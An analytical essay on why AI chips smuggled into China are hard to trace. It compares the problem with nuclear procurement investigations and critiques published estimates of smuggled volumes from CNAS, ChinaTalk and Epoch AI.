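By December 2026 reporters had found several hundred restricted servers inside China but could name the first buyer of only 22. One explanation, which is largely right, is that chips are unusually hard to trace because large legal sales hide illegal ones, any chip can take the place of another, and many buyers buy through ordinary resellers. But nuclear investigators had some of the same difficulties, and chips also have features that make them easier to recognise than most centrifuge equipment.

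### Legal sales as cover

In the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sold, but at $34,000 each, the average declared value of Megaspeed's imports, that revenue would equal about three million chips. The estimate is rough because the import value includes the server built around the chip and Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment. On the same basis, the 50,000 chips that Bloomberg could not account for at Megaspeed equal about a day and a half of Nvidia's current sales.

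Epoch AI's median estimate, extrapolated from reported cases, is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3 per cent of the computing capacity of all the AI chips in the world. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about 1 to 7 per cent. If smuggled chips were spread evenly through the legal trade, about one in every 30 chips an investigator checked at random would be smuggled.

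Investigators can narrow the search because some buyers are much less likely to smuggle than others. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) splits the quarter's data-centre revenue by type of buyer. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, paid $60.1 billion, while AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises paid $47.5 billion. No hyperscaler is named as the smuggler in any of the twelve cases of alleged diversion that Epoch AI lists, so investigators can reasonably set aside more than half of these sales by value.

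However, sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises rose 195 per cent in a year, against 71 per cent for hyperscalers. Based on those rates, the first group's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31 per cent to 44 per cent. A smuggler who poses as a neocloud or a trading firm therefore has many more lawful orders to hide among than a year ago.

Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to look for places where their purchases and shipments would blend in with ordinary trade. When they ranked what would make a country good for buying chips secretly, they put large local demand for AI chips first, ahead of weak rule of law. For moving the chips on to China, they gave most weight to busy cargo airports and container ports, followed by large electronics exports to China. Malaysia and Singapore fit both descriptions. Orders for AI servers and shipments of electronics to Hong Kong are normal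 there.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose an investigator has a test that flags suspicious shipments, such as those whose buyer is less than a year old. In this invented example, smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of 200,000 shipments, or 2,000. The test catches 80 per cent of the diverted shipments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 1,600 diverted shipments and 9,900 of the 198,000 legitimate ones, so only about 14 per cent of the flagged shipments were diverted.

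Now suppose the investigator applies the same test to 10,000 shipments, of which smugglers have diverted 30 per cent.

| | 1 per cent diverted | 30 per cent diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments tested | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Diverted shipments | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Diverted shipments flagged | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Honest shipments flagged | 9,900 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14 per cent | 87 per cent |

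In general, if *p* is the share of shipments diverted, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of honest shipments that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The formula does not include the number of shipments. If the investigator tested 10,000 shipments with 1 per cent diverted, the test would flag 80 diverted shipments and 495 legal ones, and 14 per cent of the flags would again be correct. A large legal trade therefore makes a test less reliable only by lowering the share of shipments that are diverted. If an investigator can find a part of the trade where diversion is concentrated, the total number of shipments matters much less.

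Volume does affect how much work is left. The investigator has 11,500 flags to check in the first case and 2,750 in the second. CNAS wrote in June 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. If they split the 11,500 flags, each officer would have more than 1,900 to check.

Investigators can also improve the odds by adding a second test. A flag from the first test multiplies the odds that a shipment is diverted by 80/5, or 16, which raises them from 1:99 to 16:99. A second test of the same quality would multiply them by 16 again, and 72 per cent of the shipments flagged by both tests would be diverted. Investigators would miss more diverted shipments, though, because both tests would flag only 1,280 of the 2,000.

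This works only if the tests' errors are independent. Megaspeed, for example, failed both the balance test and the capacity test, but both tests used the same import total.

Nobody has published the error rates of a test for diverted chips. The best evidence on real screening comes from the nuclear work of Arterburn and colleagues. In their trial on a weekly delivery of records, about 96 per cent of the simpler model's flags were right, and it wrongly flagged only about one honest shipment in 3,000. That model had the easier job of recognising companies already on government lists. Their autoencoder picked out unknown companies, and the US government later listed at least 8 per cent of them. The share that deserved listing may be higher, since officials don't list every company that does. The gap between 96 and 8 per cent suggests how much a reliable list helps, and chip investigators don't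 have one for resellers.

### Companies instead of shipments

Diversion may be concentrated in a few large cases. In Epoch AI's table of allegations, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of 282,000 H100 equivalents, or 89 per cent. Neither case has led to a conviction, and the Megaspeed figure is an unexplained gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Still, if the table is roughly right, a search for one or two very large buyers would have found most of the chips in it.

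A case in Singapore suggests the same on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors there have charged Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese executive of two companies called Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions, averaging about 22 servers each. According to the charges, both companies had grounds to suspect that Aperia had committed crimes involving these servers. An investigator screening individual sales might have passed over each of the 41, but adding them up by buyer would have shown two companies buying from the same seller.

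Grouping by company can raise the share of diverted goods in the group under examination, which matters most in the formula, and it reduces the work. *The New York Times* found more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, but reporters had only one company to visit. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites a person familiar with the Commerce Department who counted 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies. A well-staffed newsroom could look into that many companies one by one if it knew which they were.

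In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated how many chips each smuggling method could deliver in 2025 if Chinese buyers made a serious effort. They thought many shell companies placing small orders would bring in about 1,500 chips, and a few cloud providers buying in bulk as fronts about 14,000. They also expected smuggling costs to reduce value for money by about 20 per cent for the small orders and 3 per cent for the bulk orders. Their totals now look far too low, because Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips. But they seem to have been right that bulk buying would bring in more chips than small orders.

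This concentration may come partly from how cases reach the public, since prosecutors and reporters are more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a trader who sends three servers a month to Hong Kong. Epoch AI thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected, and it describes much of the resale that reporters saw in China as small in scale. If the undetected part consists of thousands of small traders, company-level searches would find another large case like Megaspeed but miss most of the rest.

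Not every large buyer is a suspect. CBS News reports that Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, almost three times Bloomberg's figure of $4.6 billion up to November 2025. Other newspapers have reported later deliveries, but these are far too small to explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, Megaspeed looked like a successful neocloud, and Nvidia treated it as one. Investigators can use size to decide where to look first, but they have to count the machines or follow them onward to find evidence of diversion.

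Choosing which route to search can also help. An AI server arriving in Malaysia is usually going to a data centre, so a search of arrivals will turn up mostly honest buyers. Apart from repairs and returns, a data centre has little reason to send a new server on to Hong Kong. C4ADS searched this onward leg for its 2026 study, and all 50 shipments it found were going to places where the chips could not go without an American licence. Smugglers have the most reason to falsify the papers on this leg, though, which is probably why C4ADS found so few.

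The American licence rule of November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries could also help officials narrow the search. The rule largely exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent, as MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* explains, so officials will examine the smaller companies and leave most hyperscalers alone. Malaysia has also required permits since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, so an official who sees a server leave without a permit has a good reason to stop it. Neither government publishes its licences, so outsiders can't run the same check.

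### Nuclear orders were large too

Nuclear procurement can involve more items than chip smuggling, so centrifuge parts are not necessarily easier to trace on the basis of volume. Libya's order for 10,000 P2 centrifuges came to about a million components, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025.

| Flow | Size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
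| Libya's order for P2 centrifuges | About 1,000,000 components | Ordered, and only partly delivered |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI, median) | 466,000 chips | An estimate, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imports of 86 Indian nuclear contractors, January 2017 to July 2019 | 124,089 shipments | Mostly goods for ordinary business |
| Pakistani supply network traced by C4ADS | 35,872 shipments | Trade of 3,080 companies, most of them under no suspicion |

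The rows count different things, and a box of small aluminium parts is easier to move than a server. The chip trade is worth far more money, but the Indian contractors' imports alone are more than half the size of the 200,000 shipments in the illustration above, and the share that mattered was similarly small. Orders from India's Rare Materials Plant to seven of its suppliers were worth about 3 per cent of what those suppliers imported. This happens to match Epoch AI's figure for the smuggled share of the world's chips, but that figure measures computing capacity rather than a few companies' purchases.

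Nuclear investigators therefore also had a dilution problem. In Pakistan, C4ADS started from known buyers, which narrowed the search to 46 companies. In Libya's case, nobody outside government had a starting point until the inspectors arrived. The million parts then led back to only about half a dozen main workshops.

Arterburn and colleagues point out that officials now handle 20 times as many trade transactions as when governments designed the nuclear controls. The growth makes pumps and valves harder to find, as well as chips. Software has offset some of this difficulty, because one person can now search millions of records that would have filled a warehouse when Khan's buyers placed their first orders.

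### One more chip or one missing part

Chips of the same kind are close to perfect substitutes, meaning that one can do another's job. A country with 100,000 H100s that obtains 1,000 more has about 1 per cent more computing capacity, whoever supplied them. The unit "H100 equivalent" relies on this substitutability, since it adds up chips of different models as if they were amounts of one substance.

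A workshop can complete only as many centrifuges as its scarcest part allows. If Libya had received enough of all but one of the P2's roughly 100 components for 10,000 machines, but only enough of the last one for 500, it could have built only 500 centrifuges. Stopping the supplier of that one component would have cut the size of Libya's plant by 95 per cent.

Losing a chip supplier reduces China's supply only by that supplier's share. If every chip in the alleged Supermicro scheme had reached China, which prosecutors have not claimed, the 141,000 H100 equivalents would be about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total, and China would still have had the other four-fifths. So the supplier of a critical centrifuge part can matter far more to an investigator than a chip smuggler who moves the same quantity of goods.

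Investigators can also learn more about a buyer from complementary parts. Almost nobody outside an enrichment programme has a use for a finished centrifuge rotor, and whoever ordered one must also be trying to get the other components, which suggests what to look for next. But someone who finds a smuggled H100 learns only that a Chinese buyer wanted computing power. That buyer could be a university, an online shop or a laboratory working for the army, and any of them could resell the chip to another.

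The contrast is weaker in practice because the argument about missing parts assumes that the buyer can't find another supplier. Odyssey got its licence within two months of the United States listing Pegasus, the trader it replaced. Many European suppliers told themselves that a competitor would take any order they refused, and for common goods they were probably right. Libya also bought a complete workshop to make its own spares. Finding one supplier hurts a programme most when few firms can make the part. Pakistan was still buying some parts and materials abroad three decades after Khan began, which suggests that few firms could make them.

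Training a large model requires linking thousands of chips, which takes fast networking cards, a suitable data hall and a lot of electricity. A thousand H100s scattered among a hundred small firms add to China's total capacity but can't easily train one model together. Nvidia's networking cards may therefore be useful to trace alongside the chips, especially since reporters found more than 10,000 of the cards listed at one Shanghai site.

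In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that nobody would risk smuggling Nvidia's systems because they would lose access to its services, including parts and repairs, according to a *New York Times* account of the closed meeting carried by The Business Times. This does not seem to have deterred many buyers. CNAS wrote a month later that smuggled chips had not been much more expensive in China than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers in 2024 waited weeks for them. If losing repairs made the machines much less useful, fewer people would probably have bought them at those prices.

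Nvidia's chips are good substitutes for each other but have been much harder to replace with anything else, including Chinese chips. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. This helps explain why people smuggle Nvidia's.

### Ordinary goods from ordinary sellers

This hardware often passes through several hands, including local distributors, before anyone installs it. The Straits Times, carrying Bloomberg's report on the Shanghai rack, adds that many smuggled machines were first sold to buyers in countries without restrictions. A smuggler in Johor orders the same server model as a hospital there, so a distributor reading the order form finds no odd dimension or unusual material to ask about.

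CNAS found that American chip companies often do not know where their chips end up, and it blames the law as much as the supply chain. A company commits a crime under American export law only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving the company knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Companies that do the minimum are therefore fairly safe, and checking customers thoroughly may turn up something that creates legal trouble. CNAS also notes that chip companies lack arms makers' long experience with sensitive exports.

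*The New York Times* found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use the machines, and to accept in-person inspections. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, told the newspaper that Nvidia was doing its best in an industry "where checking the box was sufficient" and that regulators should state exactly what they want. He has a fair point about the rules on paper, which have changed often, but Nvidia could have hired more people to check its customers whatever the regulators did.

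Like chips, the pumps, gauges and valves for a centrifuge plant come from catalogues and pass through ordinary traders. MKS sold its pressure gauges to semiconductor factories by the thousand before some turned up at Natanz. The unknown company that Arterburn and colleagues found near an enrichment site had imported lathes, valves, ball bearings, chemical scrubbers and spectrophotometers, which measure how a sample absorbs light. Some types of lathe, valve and bearing are on the nuclear control lists, but the trade records were not detailed enough to tell whether the company had imported those types.

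Centrifuge buyers have to have some parts custom-made. A workshop that makes a part to a customer's drawing sees the exact dimensions, the metal and the quantity, and can ask what the part is for. Khan's network still found firms that didn't ask, or that accepted the answer, such as the Swiss company that Urs Tinner allegedly used for a motor component. But when inspectors and police later reached these firms, the drawings and orders were strong evidence. An invoice for a standard server, by contrast, looks like any other invoice.

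### When a start-up orders more than it can run

If the product is ordinary, a seller has to judge the customer, and Nvidia and American officials disagree about how. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a start-up called OBON. Officials pointed out that the company did not have 100 megawatts of data-centre space. Nvidia held that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign.

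At about 1.3 kilowatts a chip, 100 megawatts would run more than 75,000 H100s before any allowance for cooling. A shortage on that scale would concern most sellers. But Nvidia has a reasonable argument that flagging buyers who don't yet have the space would catch many honest start-ups. A neocloud typically signs up customers, borrows money, orders servers and leases space at about the same time, and deliveries often run ahead of construction. In the terms used earlier, *f* might be well above 5 per cent.

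The officials still have the stronger argument, because a seller can run more checks after the first test. An honest start-up with a growth plan should be able to show a signed lease, an agreement with the electricity company or a building permit, and the seller can call the landlord. The seller can also send each batch only once the previous one is running. This would barely affect an honest buyer, who can't use servers without somewhere to put them, but a smuggler would have to install and run every batch before getting the next.

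A customer that passes these checks could still be dishonest, since smugglers have allegedly got past Nvidia's own inspectors. A lack of space doesn't show where the chips went, but it is a reason to hold the next shipment until someone finds out.

### What gives a chip away

Chips do have an advantage for investigators over most nuclear goods. The customs searches showed that a model name such as "H100" is enough to identify a controlled product, while a word such as "valve" is not. Investigators also have few companies to ask, because Nvidia designs most of the relevant chips and a few others, including Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte, build them into servers.

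The newest systems are also conspicuous. A GB300 NVL72 rack is about the size of a very large fridge and weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. The Taiwanese forklift case suggests that weight alone does not stop smugglers, but weight does help investigators. An airline has to know how heavy its cargo is, so a smuggler can change the description on the form more easily than the weight. This help is limited because most of the servers in the known cases hold eight chips and are much smaller than a rack, and some of the most expensive shipments in C4ADS's study had no weight entered.

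A large installation of AI chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide from the landlord or the power company. Chips also lose value every time Nvidia releases a better one, whereas a stolen centrifuge part can stay useful in storage for years. Owners therefore have good reason to switch their chips on quickly, and to sell or borrow against those they can't use. Inside China, though, heavy electricity use isn't evidence of smuggling, because a data center full of Huawei chips draws power too.

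Open resale probably helps investigators most. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024 and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Even so, anyone who could read Chinese and had an internet connection could have found the sellers, which was impossible with Khan's network.

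Finding the goods is easier still if someone on site can open them up. CNAS points out that researchers traced American chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage. In Libya, IAEA inspectors could walk through the stores. No one has that access in China, where a researcher who tried to collect evidence, particularly with the help of Chinese citizens, would risk the attention of the security services.

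Investigators have difficulty connecting a recognised chip with a person who broke the law. According to IBTimes UK, Nvidia has cautioned that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the equipment's destination can all be different. The trade records of Aivres's shipments to South-East Asia, for example, list the seller, the buyers and many of the chips, but do not identify anyone who broke the law.

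With nuclear goods, more often than with chips, investigators have grounds to suspect the buyer but cannot tell whether the goods are controlled. C4ADS had good reason to think that some of Sunton Tech's customers were buying for weapons programmes, but could not say whether any item in the shipments was on a control list.

According to CNAS, officials would need the exporter's business identity, the names of the people involved and the devices' serial numbers to act on a chip smuggling case. Outside researchers can sometimes get the serial numbers from a Chinese loan filing. The rest is usually in private sales records, which companies do not have to share with researchers.

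## Estimating the smuggling that nobody has seen

Investigators can estimate how many chips smugglers have moved in total even when they cannot name the person behind a diverted server. CNAS did this for 2024, the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added a figure for 2025, and Epoch AI built a larger model covering both years. All three start with the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found, then estimate how much smuggling those cases leave out.

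The researchers calculate their estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range of values, some likelier than others. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates a total and repeats this many times (200,000 for ChinaTalk). The median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in the ranges the researchers chose, so if a range is wrong, the true figure may lie outside the interval.

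### Sellers multiplied by sales

In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who later wrote the CNAS study, gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025, they put the 2024 total at about 140,000. Between the two estimates, newspapers reported single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, the largest of which equaled more than a third of the forecast.

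Most of the CNAS estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had counted about 70 sellers online, and the researchers' own searches found a similar number. They used a range of 38 to 150 to allow for the true figure being half or double that. They also used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. The low end matches the average in press reports, about 200 chips a year, and the high end allows for dealers who regularly fill orders for hundreds of chips.

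Anyone can check the result roughly by hand. For a quantity that varies by multiples, a sensible midpoint is the square root of the product of its two ends. This gives about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, or about 118,000 chips a year. The two low ends would give about 8,000 and the two high ends 1.8 million. Most of this spread comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers. The sales range could be too high because reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, or too low because the biggest smugglers may avoid reporters.

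A second route runs through cloud companies that buy chips in bulk and divert some of them. CNAS assumed that Southeast Asia had between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. Three companies buying 32,000 chips each and diverting 70 per cent would add nearly 70,000 smuggled chips a year. CNAS gave a 75 per cent chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both routes did, and a 5 per cent chance that its framework was wrong.

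The two largest cases alleged since then, Supermicro and Megaspeed, each involve one very large buyer, so the second route probably deserves more weight, at least for 2025. The assumed share also looks reasonable, because Bloomberg could not account for 37 per cent of Megaspeed's imports, which is just below the range assumed for a dishonest cloud company.

CNAS calls its estimate an extrapolation from known cases. It says the estimate probably understates how hard smuggling is, because the researchers concentrated on ways smuggling could succeed.

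ChinaTalk took the estimate of 140,000 for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents, for a total of 452,000 over the two years. News of the Supermicro indictment had raised the 2025 median by 30 per cent, from 240,000. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, which cannot be right, because the article covers the whole of 2025.

### From the allegations to a total

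Epoch AI combines two estimates, one that starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain and one that starts with chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should appear in both, because a smuggler has to divert it and then pass it on to a user.

The diversion estimate starts with the twelve alleged cases, which together involve about 282,000 H100 equivalents. To allow for chips that may never have reached China, the researchers count between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. They then subtract about 20 per cent for inaccurate reports and divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become publicly known. The table works through these steps using the midpoint of each range.

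| Step | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| All twelve allegations | 282,000 |
| Counting three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 and half of Megaspeed's 111,000 | about 190,000 |
| After 20 per cent off for inaccurate reports | about 150,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 24.5 per cent | about 620,000 |

The published median for diversion is lower, about 530,000 H100 equivalents. Multiplying it by the detection rate suggests that the model counts roughly 130,000 of them as having arrived, slightly fewer than the midpoints give.

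Epoch AI adapts the CNAS method for its resale estimate. It keeps the CNAS range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 but uses 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer newspapers counted sellers. It puts each seller's sales at about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when Washington had banned the H20, it raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 to account for Gate of the Era, a dealer that the *Financial Times* reported had sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

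The width of the interval also depends on how much sellers' sales are assumed to rise and fall together. Using the same random sales figure for every seller would make the interval too wide, because one high draw would inflate the whole market. Drawing each seller's figure separately would make it too narrow, because high and low draws would cancel out. Epoch AI therefore let sellers differ but assumed that good and bad years affect all of them.

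Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The model assumes that 57 to 96 per cent of chips pass through dealers, with a median of 82 per cent, and scales up the total to allow for the rest. The median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
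| ChinaTalk, including the CNAS figure | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Part of the difference between the estimates comes from how they convert chips into H100 equivalents. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half H100s. ChinaTalk treated the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI counts them as 103,000 because CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, so its estimate of 280,000 chips becomes 480,000 H100 equivalents.

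### The share that came to light

Dividing by the detection rate changes the diversion estimate more than any other step. With 130,000 H100 equivalents credited as arrived, the totals would be:

| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,300,000 |
| 25 per cent | 520,000 |
| 60 per cent | about 217,000 |
| 80 per cent | about 160,000 |

Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note. The simulation probably used 60, and the 80 is probably a mistake, although the conclusion repeats it. The note gives a median of 24.5 per cent. If the rates are spread by multiples too, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5 per cent for a range of 10 to 60 and 28.3 per cent for a range of 10 to 80.

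In late November 2026, Epoch AI's publications page, *Geopolitics of AI*, still showed the April figures and did not mark the report as updated, though it marks others that way. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, but it matters to anyone who believes that investigators have found most of the smuggling, because it concerns whether the model allows for their having found 80 per cent.

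Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI chose its median estimate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it puts it at 33 per cent. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender through company records also exposes earlier deals. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the rate is 25 per cent rather than 15 or 50.

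Official case numbers don't help much either. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government counts 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That count leaves out schemes that no official has noticed, and officials may know of others long before the public does. Epoch AI notes a long gap in the Supermicro case between BIS holding the shipments and prosecutors announcing charges.

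A single rate also fits poorly when cases differ so much in size. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 106,000 of the 130,000 credited as arrived, and the ten smaller cases about 24,000. If investigators have found 60 per cent of what the largest schemes moved but only 10 per cent of what small traders moved, the total would be about 177,000 plus 240,000, or 417,000. That is within the published interval, but more than half would have come from small traders, who account for only 11 per cent of the allegations. An official choosing between watching a few big buyers and watching hundreds of traders would need that split, which the national total doesn't show.

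### What two cases can do to the total

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89 per cent of the alleged total, and dividing by the detection rate magnifies any uncertainty about them. With the midpoints from the table of steps, the estimate of total diversion would be about 440,000 if Megaspeed had diverted nothing and about 810,000 if it had diverted all 50,000 missing chips, a difference larger than all twelve allegations combined.

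The detection rate is supposed to allow for smuggling that nobody has found yet. A newly discovered scheme should therefore move chips from the undetected part of the estimate to the detected part, and raise the total only if the scheme is larger than the researchers expected. But if they add the new case to the list and divide by the same rate, every extra 1,000 chips raises the total by more than 3,000. They should raise the detection rate too, at least a little. ChinaTalk may have been right to increase its 2025 figure after the Supermicro news, since the case was enormous, but the 30 per cent increase also shows how little the earlier estimate had allowed for a case of that size.

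The disclosures of November 2026 should not change the total much by themselves. Commerce's listing of Megaspeed did not include a number of chips. The nearly 400 servers that *The New York Times* found in Chinese loan filings would hold about 3,200 chips. Adding them to Epoch AI's list could count some chips twice, because the list already includes Aperia, the first buyer of 22 Dell servers found in such filings. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese indictment of August, which The Business Times values at nearly $40 million, would add about half a per cent to the allegations.

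The loan filings could matter more for the resale estimate. If companies linked to Alice Huang received servers through their own contacts abroad, some large buyers bypassed the dealers whom reporters interviewed. Lowering the share that passes through dealers from 82 to 57 per cent would raise the resale median from 700,000 to about a million. But nobody has shown how those servers reached China, so there is no reason yet to change the figure.

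Prosecutors may eventually narrow Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed. By early December they had sent Nvidia subpoenas about the company and about the alleged Supermicro diversion, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*, which notes that such investigations can end without charges. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports an allegation that servers Megaspeed acquired ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. If prosecutors proved that, Epoch AI could no longer use zero as the bottom of its range.

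### Do the estimates confirm one another?

The diversion and resale estimates overlap a good deal, as Epoch AI expected, since both measure the same trade. The overlap is reassuring only to the extent that the two estimates rest on separate evidence.

The diversion and resale estimates are in one respect more separate than they look. Five of the twelve cases appear on both lists, but those five involve only about 9,000 H100 equivalents. Most of the diversion figure comes from an American indictment and from Bloomberg's comparison of customs records with inspections, while the resale figure comes mainly from reporters' conversations with dealers.

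The larger overlap may be hidden, because Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers in the *Financial Times* report and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of those servers came through the scheme in the indictment. This isn't an error in a model that treats diversion and resale as two views of the same chips, but a reader should not add the two figures.

The diversion model can also be made to agree with almost any resale figure between about 160,000 and 1.3 million, because its detection rate can be anywhere from 10 per cent to 60 or 80 per cent. A rate of about 19 per cent matches the actual resale median of 700,000. If the dealers' figures had given a median of 300,000, a rate of 43 per cent would have matched it.

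Epoch AI's method of combining the two estimates also makes the result look more certain. The method draws a value from each estimate and averages them, giving more weight to diversion. When a few possible values are very high, averaging raises the median. For example, if each estimate could be 1, 2 or 9 with equal probability, each would have a median of 2, but the average of one draw from each would have a median of 5. This is why the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure than to the more heavily weighted diversion figure, as Epoch AI points out.

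Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. The combined low end, 290,000, is higher than that of either estimate alone. If the draws had risen and fallen together, the low end would have stayed between 180,000 and 230,000. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, which is doubtful because both depend partly on what a small group of reporters and prosecutors chose to pursue. The wider range is probably safer to quote.

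The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its method for the resale side from CNAS, and received comments on its draft from Grunewald and from Aqib Zakaria, who made the ChinaTalk estimate. The organisations have usefully checked one another's reasoning, but a mistaken assumption about sales per dealer would affect all three estimates.

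ChinaTalk estimated that all the computing power available to China, including rented machines abroad, was equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with an interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. As a check, a colleague separately estimated what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. The match does not confirm the smuggling figure, because replacing the 452,000 smuggled H100 equivalents in the total with 200,000 or 1.3 million would change it to about 2.5 or 3.6 million, both inside the interval.

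Customs statistics offer a more useful comparison. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smugglers would produce this pattern if they lied to Malaysian customs but declared the goods fairly honestly in China, where American rules do not apply. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro allegations, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips.

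This evidence does not depend on dealers' claims or indictments, but some of the servers may contain no AI chips. Customs offices also commonly record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are first sent, so a Malaysian-made server that travelled through Hong Kong could appear in one set of figures but not the other. Still, if even half the difference is smuggling, one route accounts for about 50,000 chips, and the lowest estimates for China as a whole become hard to believe.

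### Khan's unknown customers

No think tank or journalist appears to have published a comparable total for Khan's trade. Researchers knew roughly what Libya had ordered and part of what Iran had received, but they wanted to know whether the network had another customer, not how many parts it had sold worldwide.

Pakistan's accounts disagreed even about Khan's known customers. Pakistani officials said a few days before his confession in February 2004 that he had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. That month, President Musharraf said the investigation had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. The Arms Control Association reported that Khan's written confession was 12 pages long and that there was no way to tell whether it was accurate or complete.

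Other evidence shows only opportunities to sell, not completed sales. Iraq received an offer but apparently no goods, and Mohamed ElBaradei spoke of negotiations in 20 countries without saying how many of them bought anything. Khan's complete bank records might have helped. He reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone, and investigators could have compared his income with the sales they knew about, much as Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with its installed machines. An unexplained surplus would have pointed to another buyer, but nobody has published such a comparison.

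Counting the parts that the workshops made but Libya never received would not have shown whether another country had bought them either. A hundred thousand parts might be spares in a Pakistani store or most of what another country needed for a small enrichment plant. The network also sold drawings, which buyers can copy, so the number of sales would not measure how far the designs had spread.

If researchers had applied a detection rate of 25 per cent to the three known customers, they would have estimated twelve in all, but an inspector could not have used that estimate without the names of the other nine.

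A chip total is more useful because governments want to know how much computing power China has gained despite the controls. If smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China, as Epoch AI estimates, the controls have a serious leak wherever the individual chips went. If the true figure were nearer the low end of CNAS's range for 2024, about 1 per cent of the capacity China gained that year, spending much more on enforcement would be harder to justify. A total helps far less when officials worry about a particular user, such as a university doing military research. A few hundred chips there might matter more than 10,000 at an online shop, and officials would have to identify that buyer, as they would have had to identify Khan's.

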